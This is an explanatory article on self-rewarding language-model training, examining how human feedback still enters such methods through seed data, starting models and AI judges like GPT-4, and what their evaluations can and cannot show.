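# Hidden human feedback in AI-judged evaluations of self-improving language models

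## What self-rewarding models claim and how the claim is tested

Self-rewarding training is a way of fine-tuning a language model in which the model scores its own answers and then learns to prefer the ones it scored higher. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced it in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) to get past a limit in the usual methods, which depend on people reading several answers and recording which is better. Their main evidence was a rising score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 compares the answers. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so human feedback had shaped the judge. How well the score supports the claim of getting past human feedback therefore depends on what "getting past" means.

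### From a base model to a preference-trained one

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, produced two relevant sentences and stopped.

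Supervised fine-tuning closes much of that gap. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and continue the same next-token training on only those examples. This teaches the model to answer prompts but gives it no information about which of two passable answers is better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs on a set of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language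 model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

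Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and takes as the reward a measure of how much more probable an answer has become since training began:

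$$s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps it close to its starting point. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$ over the pairs, which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with $s$ in place of $r$. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest for pairs the model orders wrongly. In the setting Rafailov and colleagues describe, people choose the winners, but the formula takes only a winner and a loser as input, so it works the same way no matter who or what chose them.

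### Language models as judges

Comparing answers by hand is slow and expensive, both in training and in evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the use of strong language models as judges instead. The judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to give a verdict. In pairwise comparison, the model receives a question and two answers, and must pick one or declare a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score. Researchers can also include a correct solution in the prompt, which helps with mathematics.

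Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They expected models such as GPT-4 to be able to stand in for people because developers often train them with RLHF, so they "already exhibit strong human alignment". This is a sensible reason to trust the judge to track human preferences, but it becomes awkward when the judge's verdicts are used as evidence that a model no longer needs those preferences.

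### One iteration of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a small set of human-written and human-ranked material from the Open Assistant dataset, along with examples of how to grade an answer. This produced the seed model, $M_1$.

1. A language model writes a new prompt, with existing prompts as examples to imitate. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model.
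2. $M_1$ answers the prompt four times. Generation involves random sampling, so the answers differ.
3. $M_1$ grades each of its four answers from 0 to 5. The grading instructions award points cumulatively for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades vary from one attempt to the next, the researchers averaged three per answer.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preferred and rejected pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
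5. DPO on the collected pairs turns $M_1$ into $M_2$.

Suppose the four averages for some prompt are 4.3, 3.7, 3.0 and 2.3. Training uses the first answer as the winner and the fourth as the loser, and leaves out the middle two. $M_2$ then writes and grades the answers for the next round, which produces $M_3$. The experiment ended after two rounds of DPO, which used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively.

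Each new model in this loop grades the answers used to train its successor, whereas the reward model in RLHF usually stays frozen while the language model trains against it. Yuan and colleagues hoped that the models would get better at grading as they got better at answering, so they compared each model's grades with held-out human rankings. Agreement on pairs of answers rose from 78.7% for $M_1$ to 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$, although the training data included no further grading examples.

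### The motive, the results and the hedges

The paper opens by claiming that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback". Yuan and colleagues argue that reward models built on human preferences may be limited by human performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model. In slides for an ICML talk, they add that annotators must read answers carefully to rank them, which gets harder as the answers improve, especially when they are long and require expertise. The talk bases the method on the observations that models keep improving as long as they get good judgements on their answers, and that language models can supply good judgements. For the second observation, the slides cite work that uses GPT-4 as an evaluator. GPT-4's ability as a judge is therefore part of the case for the method, and GPT-4 also evaluates the results.

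On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model. The win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, was 9.94% for $M_1$, 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. $M_3$ scored higher than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one 2023 version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score rose from 6.78 for $M_1$ to 7.25 for $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models without using GPT-4 as a judge. They graded a small sample of answers themselves and ran nine standard benchmarks with known answers, on which performance stayed about the same or fell slightly.

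*Self-Rewarding Language Models* describes its results as preliminary. They come from only three iterations in a single setting, and the paper says the improvement "likely saturates" in realistic conditions. One language model supplied the training reward and another supplied some of the final scores, which the paper acknowledges "may require a deeper analysis than we have provided". An article in The Decoder, *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback*, says it is unclear whether a high score would carry over into practice, because GPT-4 as a judge favours long outputs and models trained on GPT-4's own outputs.

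Later work has kept both the claim and the way of testing it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the loop by having the model also grade its own grading, and reports gains over the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three automatically judged benchmarks, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the motive almost unchanged and describes the models as improving "without external feedback". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. It calls self-reward methods scalable but lists spurious rewards, bias and weak judge calibration among their faults.

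### The objection and a first reply

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training: next-token prediction on a large body of text, then fine-tuning with RLHF. It gives almost no further detail. GPT-4 was thus trained on human preferences, and its verdicts determine the win rate, which is the main reason to believe that $M_3$ is better than $M_1$. Although Yuan and colleagues took people out of the training loop, their evaluation still depends on human feedback through GPT-4.

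The influence is indirect, but that is a weak defence. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the prompts also had no human labels, and a network supplied the reward. Researchers still call this learning from human feedback, because the reward model passes on the contractors' preferences. Yuan and colleagues make the same observation about RLHF in their paper.

A better reply is that if paid readers had graded $M_3$'s finished answers instead of GPT-4, their grades would not have trained $M_3$, because they would have arrived after the last change to its weights. The same is true when the grader is a model that learned from people.

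Researchers ordinarily don't count the human judgments used to evaluate a model as training data. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare InstructGPT's outputs with GPT-3's on test prompts, and the labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. The paper's count of training data leaves those comparisons out. In a similar test by OpenAI, human labelers preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. Both models had also learned from human labels, but those were separate labels collected earlier for training.

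The reply holds only if the grading has no effect on which model the researchers end up with. If they use a judge's scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, the judge's preferences can influence the result.

### Three claims of independence

Even with that condition met, the reply answers only one reading of the objection. "Human feedback returns through the evaluation" could mean that human labels from the evaluation helped to train the model, that the evaluation can only reward what people would have liked anyway, or that the evaluation repeats the mistakes of the training. Each reading would undermine a different claim.

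The most modest claim is the no-new-labels claim, which says that the model improved without anyone collecting further human labels for the training iterations. Checking the part about labels means finding out who wrote the prompts, scored the answers and chose the final model during the training run. How GPT-4 was trained doesn't matter here if GPT-4 only graded the finished model, though the quality of the judge does matter to whether the model improved at all. The claim covers only new labels, since nobody disputes that the seed data came from people. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a gain "without additional human feedback" in its conclusion and, two sentences later, recommends self-improvement "without any human feedback". The second phrase would also exclude the human seed data, so evidence that no labels were added is not enough to support it.

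The method is interesting because of a bolder idea, the no-human-ceiling claim, that the quality of human preference judgements does not limit improvement. Having paid readers grade $M_3$ would not settle this claim, because they might not recognize an answer better than their own judgement could have picked out. Yuan and colleagues also describe more than one ceiling. In their introduction, they raise the possibility of reward models superior to any that could be trained "from the original human-authored seed data alone". That ceiling is set by a few thousand examples, and a fair test would compare the model with a conventional reward model trained on the same examples. In their conclusion, they speak of improvement beyond the human preferences that developers typically use to build such models. This second ceiling is much harder to pass, and testing it requires tasks where people's preferences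 are sometimes wrong and something other than preference can show it, such as mathematical problems with known answers or programs that can be checked by running tests.

The AlpacaEval result is far below that second ceiling. With a win rate of 20.44%, $M_3$ still lost to GPT-4 Turbo on roughly four prompts in five. Superhuman feedback is an extrapolation from this result, and Yuan and colleagues present it as a possibility.

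One might hope for theory to fill the gap. Fu and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the influence of the initial model fades exponentially with the number of iterations, and this sounds like freedom from whatever people put into the seed. The definitions are narrower than that. In their analysis the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, with no grading prompt at all. The quantity that drives the result is

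$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer the model currently finds most probable. A large $\kappa_t$ means that the model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, and iteration brings the number under control. In the accompanying result on a single update, failure means giving the model's own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. A model could succeed by this standard while growing confident in bad answers. The theorem therefore explains how the loop can become stable, and it leaves open whether the stable point lies above or below the level of human judgement.

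There remains the independent-confirmation claim: the published score checks the improvement with errors unrelated to those of the training judge, the model whose grades decided what to reinforce. Take a pair of answers of which one really is better. Let $T$ be the event that the training judge picks the worse one, and $E$ the event that the evaluation judge does. Unrelated errors means

$$P(E \mid T) = P(E)$$

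If $P(E \mid T)$ is higher than $P(E)$, the evaluation judge is more likely to err where the training judge erred, and some of the damage done in training will raise the score. The most likely shared error is a bias toward long answers. If the training judge overrates them, the model will learn to write them, and an evaluation judge with the same bias will score the change as an improvement.

Human graders would not automatically solve this problem, because $M_1$ had learned to grade partly from human rankings and could have picked up the annotators' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem, since the people who rated InstructGPT had also supplied its training data. They added a second group of labelers who had produced none of that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The result therefore did not depend on the original contractors' particular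 preferences, though it could still reflect preferences the two groups shared.

The original paper on self-rewarding models includes a small human comparison. Yuan and colleagues took 50 instructions, had three of the authors judge each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and used the majority verdict. Later iterations showed a larger advantage over the baseline, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This evidence doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, but the sample is small and the graders had a stake in the method.

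More recent papers on iterative alignment tend to add a second kind of check. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 500 AlpacaEval pairs with those of one human annotator, then repeats the evaluation with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini and finds the ranking of methods unchanged. Agreement among three judges from one company rules out a fluke of one judge, but not a bias that all three share. A more informative test would be to collect pairs where a known answer or a failed program shows that the training judge is wrong, and count how often the evaluation judge makes the same mistake.

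## Human labels inside the training runs

Whether people labelled anything for a training run depends on its inputs, which can be checked before anyone evaluates the finished model. Yuan and colleagues describe their inputs in enough detail to check each one. Besides the base model, Llama 2 70B, they used four inputs that human judgement had shaped: example answers, example gradings, the grading instructions and the new prompts. For each, it matters whether the paper discloses it, whether it contains preference labels (records that someone judged one answer better than another), and whether the method could work without it.

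### Example answers and example gradings

The example answers come from Open Assistant, a public dataset with several human-written replies to a prompt, ranked by people. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 English exchanges from the start of conversations and kept only the top-ranked replies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these exchanges and used a model with no other fine-tuning as their baseline.

The paper discloses all of this. The examples are demonstrations in form, because the model sees one good reply per prompt and never the lower-ranked ones, but human preferences decided which replies it saw. That filter would be easy to remove, since randomly chosen replies from the dataset would also be human-written, but the paper reports no such run. Removing the human answers entirely is harder, because the loop needs a model that can follow a grading instruction.

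Human preferences enter the example gradings more directly. The model had to learn to grade answers out of 5, but Open Assistant contains rankings, not grades. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the baseline model give each ranked reply a short justification and a score, and kept only the gradings whose order agreed with the human order. If annotators had ranked replies A, B and C from best to worst, scores of 5, 4 and 2 would pass, but 4, 5 and 2 would fail, however sensible the justifications. The researchers then removed some of the examples scored 4, the most common score, which left 1,630 for training and 541 for evaluation.

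A model wrote these justifications, but human rankings determined which ones $M_1$ learned from. The examples are preference labels in a different format, and the paper discloses their source. They also account for most of the model's improvement as a judge. The baseline agreed with the annotators' ordering on 65.1% of held-out pairs, $M_1$ on 78.7%, and $M_3$ on 81.7%. The human-filtered examples therefore produced 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained, before the model began rewarding itself.

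The same examples had almost no effect on the model's answers. When GPT-4 compared $M_1$ with the baseline, each won about 31% of the time. The human rankings could therefore change the answers only through the grades $M_1$ gave once the loop began, and the loop depends on those grades to rank answers. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the fine-tuning data, without pairing them with rejected answers, and found no improvement over the baseline.

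In an appendix, the researchers ran the same loop without the judging examples, starting from the baseline model. This model often failed to give a score in the required format. When it did give a score, it tended to give a 4, so many answers tied. The loop produced 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, while the main experiment produced several thousand per round from the same number of prompts. The models still improved on the baseline in each round, but they ended far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$.

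The method can thus run without the judging examples, but with worse results. The cause is harder to identify, because the stripped-down run had both a weaker judge and far fewer pairs. Perhaps the model mainly needed to learn the format and to use the whole scale, which examples from another source could have taught it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such source, a method called Self-Taught Evaluators. It constructs a good and an inferior response to each instruction, then keeps the model's reasoning when its verdict matches the known order. Yuan and colleagues' method filters in the same way, but uses a human ranking instead of a constructed label. Replacing the 1,630 judging examples with constructed ones would show how much the human rankings themselves contributed.

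### Grading instructions and new prompts

The researchers wrote the one-page grading instructions and printed them in full. The instructions reflect opinions about what makes a good answer. For instance, the fourth point requires an answer to be clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth rewards answers that are engaging and show expert knowledge. The instructions are not preference labels, however, because they don't compare one answer with another.

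Human preference labels did, however, help select the grading instructions. In preliminary experiments, Yuan and colleagues compared several versions by how well the baseline model's grades matched human rankings. Their own version, which adds up points, reached the 65.1% agreement already mentioned. An alternative from earlier work, which has the model pick one of five described quality levels, reached 26.6%. Ties, which cannot match a ranking, may explain some of the gap, but the alternative's grades also had a slightly negative correlation with the human order (−0.18, against 0.25 for the additive version). A training loop that began with the alternative might have reinforced the worse answers.

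Both versions ask for a score out of 5 on similar grounds, and it is hard to see how the researchers would have chosen between them without human rankings or some other outside standard. That choice took only one bit of information from the rankings, but much depended on it. The paper discloses the comparison and shows that the researchers used the same evaluation examples to compare the instructions and to report the later rise to 81.7%. This reuse may slightly inflate the absolute level for the chosen instructions, but it is less likely to inflate the rise from one iteration to the next. Researchers could avoid human rankings at this step by testing the instructions on questions with known answers, though such a test would be less informative about open-ended writing.

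The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Yuan and colleagues showed it eight example prompts at a time, six from the seed data and two written by a model, and had it continue the series. They then filtered out near-duplicates and prompts with unsuitable keywords or lengths. They name the model in their training details and say in a footnote to the method description that a fixed model wrote the prompts.

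Llama 2-Chat, which supplied prompts for training the self-rewarding models, was itself trained on a large stock of human labels. When Yuan and colleagues compare their model with others on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, they cite the Llama 2 paper as an example of proprietary alignment data, with over a million annotations. Their results table marks Llama 2-Chat as a model with such data and leaves the self-rewarding models unmarked. This is defensible because the column concerns training targets, and Llama 2-Chat supplied no answers or scores, only prompts, which don't indicate which of two answers is better.

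The model that writes new prompts by imitating the seed prompts determines what the trained model practises on. Yuan and colleagues attribute their smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning to the Open Assistant seed prompts, which contain few such tasks. If the mix of seed prompts can have this effect, so can the habits of the model that imitates them. Human preferences had shaped those habits, so they influence the training indirectly, though much less than a grade does.

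The prompts are also the easiest of the four inputs to replace. The researchers say they prepared a fixed pool in advance to save time, and that prompts from real users would be ideal. They checked by hand, on 30 test cases, whether the self-rewarding models could have written the prompts. All three models produced new instructions every time, although $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to go on to answer them, so the output would need some cleaning. The researchers did not train a model on the generated prompts, so the effect on the results is unknown.

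None of the four inputs required anyone to label answers while the loop was running, and Claude 2, which helped choose when to stop training, is also a model. The claim that the loop used no new human labels therefore holds, although the model learned what a better answer looks like mainly from human rankings.

### How an instruct model hides its labels

Readers can count the human labels in Yuan and colleagues' experiment because it started from a base model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already turned into a chat assistant, partly with human preference data. Since this model could already follow instructions, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on human-written answers. They kept Yuan and colleagues' judging examples and used 20,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat had written for the earlier work. The experiment itself therefore uses 3,200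 fewer human-written examples, but far more human labelling went into the model it started from, and the paper gives no count of that labelling.

In its most exact wording, the paper claims that the training used no extra human data beyond the seed model, except for the judging examples. Fine-tuning on those examples raised the model's length-controlled win rate (an estimate of the win rate if both answers had the same length) from 22.9% to 25.5% before the first self-rewarding iteration. The win rate eventually reached 39.4%. The researchers also used human judgements to decide how many gradings to average per answer. They chose 11 because, in early experiments, a larger number gave a similar or worse correlation with human judgements.

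The mathematics of DPO shows why the seed model's labels do not disappear during later training. Rafailov and colleagues derived their method from a known result about the best trade-off between earning a reward $r$ and staying close to a reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose that a company tunes a base model $\pi_0$ in this way with a reward $r_H$ learned from human preferences. The resulting instruct model then becomes the reference for a round of self-rewarding training, with its own grades $r_S$ as the reward. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the final model $\pi_2$ satisfies

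$$\log\frac{\pi_2(a)}{\pi_2(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r_H(a)-r_H(b)}{\beta_H} + \frac{r_S(a)-r_S(b)}{\beta_S}$$

The human term remains at full size. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either answer, the human term is 2 higher for $a$, and the self-reward term is 1 higher for $b$. The final model is still about 2.7 times as likely to give $a$ as $b$. Further rounds add more self-reward terms, so the human term makes up a smaller share of the total. But human preferences also enter through $r_S$, because the first grader is the instruct model itself and each later grader descends from it. Real training stops short of this ideal optimum, and companies combine several methods to make an instruct model, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size.

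One experiment suggests that the effect matters in practice. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the standard self-rewarding method on two versions of Mistral-7B. One was the base model fine-tuned on a modest number of example answers, and the other was Mistral's own instruct model. Both were also trained on examples of judging. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the first version graded the better answer higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the instruct version did so about 60% of the time. Over three iterations, the first version's win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed, while the instruct version's rose from 16% to 28%, although almost all of that gain disappeared after adjusting for answer length.

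An instruct model differs from a lightly tuned one in more than preference labels, so this comparison cannot isolate the labels' effect. It does show that the self-improvement loop needs a competent judge at the start, and that a released instruct model can supply some of that competence without adding anything to the list of training data.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its method slightly outperforms SPPO, which relies heavily on human feedback because its external reward model learned from a large set of human and GPT-4 data. Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on human preferences. The result therefore suggests that such a model may gain little from more human feedback, but it doesn't show how either method would perform without that earlier training.

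### Later methods compared

Zhou and colleagues proposed a method to make self-generated labels more reliable. A model trained with DPO can rate an answer in two ways. It can write a grade when prompted, or its implicit reward can be calculated, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. They found that the two ratings disagreed on about half of all answer pairs. Their method trains the model to make the two ratings more consistent and uses only the pairs on which the ratings agree. This needs no new human labels, but both ratings come from the same model and can agree on a mistake.

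*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-rewarding to mathematics. The researchers returned to base models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math series, but used more outside judgement than Yuan and colleagues had. To make the judging examples, they first trained a reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels that mark individual steps of a solution as correct or incorrect. This reward model picked the best and worst of several possible next steps. OpenAI's o1 then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the pairs on which o1 was consistent and agreed with the reward model, which left about 4,200 examples for training.

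Learning from these examples raised the 7B model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-rewarding training it was 92.2%. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% and was still 95.6% after the self-rewarding rounds. All of the improvement in judging came from the seed data, an even larger share than Yuan and colleagues found. The test pairs went through the same filter as the training pairs, so these figures measure agreement with the reward model and o1, which can differ from correctness. The self-rewarding rounds did improve the models' mathematics, raising the average score on six benchmarks with known answers from 51.3 to 55.7 for the 7B model and from 55.9 to 60.6 for the 72B model.

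*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader claim that a model can improve from "zero data" even on open-ended tasks with no correct answer. A Challenger model writes tasks meant to be difficult, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. All three learn during training. The Challenger and Solver start from Qwen3 base models and use no external prompts or answers. The Judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose paper is subtitled "Scaling preference data curation via human-AI synergy".

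| Method | Starting model | Training judge | Evaluation judge | Human labels used | Independence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B (base) | The model itself | GPT-4; also three authors, and known answers | 3,200 top-ranked answers; 1,630 gradings filtered by human rankings | Possible improvement beyond human preferences |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The model itself, which also judges its own gradings | GPT-4 | Those behind the instruct model, uncounted; Yuan and colleagues' judging examples | No extra human data beyond the seed model, with the judging examples as an exception |
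| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B (base) | The model itself, step by step | None; known answers | Step labels in PRM800K, by way of a reward model | Improvement after the seed stage without additional guidance |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B after light fine-tuning; Mistral-7B-Instruct | The model itself, by written verdict and implicit reward | GPT-4 and GPT-4o; also known answers | 2,000 judging examples on Yuan and colleagues' pattern; any behind the instruct model | Preference data without human annotation or an external reward model |
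| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B (base) | Skywork-Reward-V2, updated during training | Language models for open-ended tasks; known answers elsewhere | Those behind Skywork-Reward-V2 | Zero data; no external data or human feedback |

In every row, the training iterations used no new human labels. The rows differ in whether the earlier labels are in a seed dataset, the starting weights or a separate reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly notes that methods with self-trained judges remove labelled preferences from different parts of the process, but that many keep supervised initialization, human-written prompts or "human-defined judging formats".

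The table also shows that a study can have independence in evaluation without having it in training. Zhang and colleagues used human labels, a reward model and o1 to prepare their judge, but scored the results against known answers. A modest claim can be easier to support. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, in which a reward model generates additional training data for itself, openly reports using a limited amount of human-labelled data and claims only that self-feedback gets more out of that data.

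### What "zero data" covers

Of the methods in the table, *J-Zero* has the name that least matches its inputs. Chu and colleagues disclose the Judge's origin in the experimental set-up and the limitations. They argue that it matters because a frozen judge can only push the Solver towards preferences the judge has already learned, and human preference defines quality in open-ended tasks. By their account, the starting Judge supplies a human standard, and the question is how far the training moves beyond it.

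The Judge trains on pairs of answers whose ranking is assumed in advance. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer is labelled better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks is labelled better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Neither label comes from a person or from the Judge, so the Judge avoids the circularity of learning from its own scores.

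The labels are not always right. Chu and colleagues checked them with Claude Opus 4.8, another company's model. In the first kind of pair, it preferred the Solver's answer in 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. In the second kind, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of comparisons at the first iteration, but in more than half from the fourth iteration onwards. If Claude's judgments are correct, the second kind of pair mostly taught the Judge the wrong order early in training.

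An ablation gives a rough idea of how much the existing reward model contributed. The 4B base model averaged 9.58 on three open-ended benchmarks. Training with the Judge frozen in its original state raised the average to 16.37, and training the Judge too raised it to 20.81. Chu and colleagues could thus have obtained about 60% of the gain with an existing reward model, unchanged. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the share was about 82%.

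Not all of that gain comes from human preferences, since self-play can help without them. R-Zero, which rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts, gained 3.08 points on the same open-ended benchmarks in Chu and colleagues' tests. *G-Zero* (2026), which uses no judge, gained 1.31. The model answers a question with and without a hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. Both methods differ from *J-Zero* in other ways, so the difference in gains does not isolate the reward model's effect. Still, the two methods without a human-trained reward model gained the least on the tasks where human preference defines success.

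*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has a similar gap between its name and its inputs. It reports improvement with "no access to training data", but its experiments used reward models for human preferences. Its conclusion acknowledges that, where no correct answers are available, the reward model's quality of judgement limits how good the trained model can become. Self-rewarding training was meant to remove this limit, but it returns here through the reward model, which the phrase "training data" does not cover.

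Other methods fit the phrase better. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes tasks and solves them, with feedback from an environment that can run code. The reward uses no preference labels, because a program's output shows whether an answer is correct. This limits the method to tasks where code can check the answer. Running code cannot determine, for example, which of two condolence letters is better. Like all the methods above, this one also starts with a model pretrained on human text.

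In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train randomly initialized networks on the output of computer programs, using self-play to search for programs that make useful training data. Neither the network that generates the data nor the one that learns from it trains on natural data. As they increased the computation spent on self-play, the learner's error in predicting several natural datasets fell in a regular way. The result concerns prediction at the stage where a base model normally trains on human text, and involves no chat assistant or judgement of which answer is better.

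## What human feedback contributes to a judge such as GPT-4

Human labels entered the self-rewarding models through their seed data, their starting weights or a borrowed reward model. GPT-4, which graded many of the results, was trained on separate labels from OpenAI's own raters. Those labels may explain only part of its verdicts, because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from pretraining, the next-token training that comes before any fine-tuning. People wrote most of the pretraining text, and some of it contains opinions about good and bad writing, but nobody produced it by ranking a model's answers, so only the preference training is borrowed feedback in the strict sense. If GPT-4's verdicts came almost entirely from pretraining, a win rate would still depend on human writing but hardly at all on human feedback.

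### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

The system card in the GPT-4 technical report, which covers the model's risks and the measures against them, describes a training method much like InstructGPT's. A reward model learned from human rankings to predict "the average labeler's preference". Averaging weakens preferences peculiar to one rater and keeps those that most raters share. The reward model also learned some company policy from the rankings, since OpenAI could instruct contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request.

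Part of the reward came from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier that followed a human-written rubric to sort each output into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The category determined an extra reward on some training prompts. One published rubric covers details such as whether an apology starts with "I" and whether the refusal mentions laws or company policy. OpenAI rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with these classifiers, and weighted the two signals to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences.

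GPT-4 also produced comparison pairs for the reward model, to reduce invented claims in answers that should rely only on a supplied text. It answered a prompt, listed the invented claims in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times. If the last check found no invented claims, the original answer became the rejected example and the rewrite became the preferred one. This resembles self-rewarding training, and it means that no human chose between the answers in some of GPT-4's preference data.

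The proportions of human and model-made comparisons in GPT-4's fine-tuning data are unknown. OpenAI withheld details of dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Its account of the fine-tuning doesn't give the number of raters or rankings, though it had published both for InstructGPT. It says little about the raters beyond their working conditions, such as market wages and the right to decline unpleasant tasks. OpenAI does say that most of the alignment data was in English and that its staff designed and tested the safety measures mostly from a US-centric point of view. It also planned to keep updating the model with data from real use, so later versions may have been trained on feedback that OpenAI's GPT-4 report doesn't cover.

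On a set of multiple-choice exams, the base GPT-4 model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Picking the better of two answers is also a multiple-choice question, so a judge may need little from RLHF when the better answer is the correct one. But results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses a fact over a familiar falsehood, suggest that RLHF may help even then. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF, although OpenAI had not checked the fine-tuning data for the test's questions.

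On part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but preference training made this match much worse. None of these tests measures how well the model compares two open-ended answers, which is what a judge on AlpacaEval does.

### How raters' preferences could reach a verdict

Raters influence a judge indirectly. In the earlier formula for the ideal result of preference training, the human term depends on the difference in reward between two possible outputs. When the model acts as a judge, those outputs are the verdicts "A" and "B", and the reward for replying "A" to a judging prompt differs from the reward for giving answer A to the user. Raters who rank ordinary chat answers rarely rank verdicts on other answers, so their preferences can affect the judge only if what the network learned about good answers carries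 over to naming the better one. This carry-over appears far from complete in small models, where Zhou and colleagues found frequent disagreement between a model's implicit reward and its written grades.

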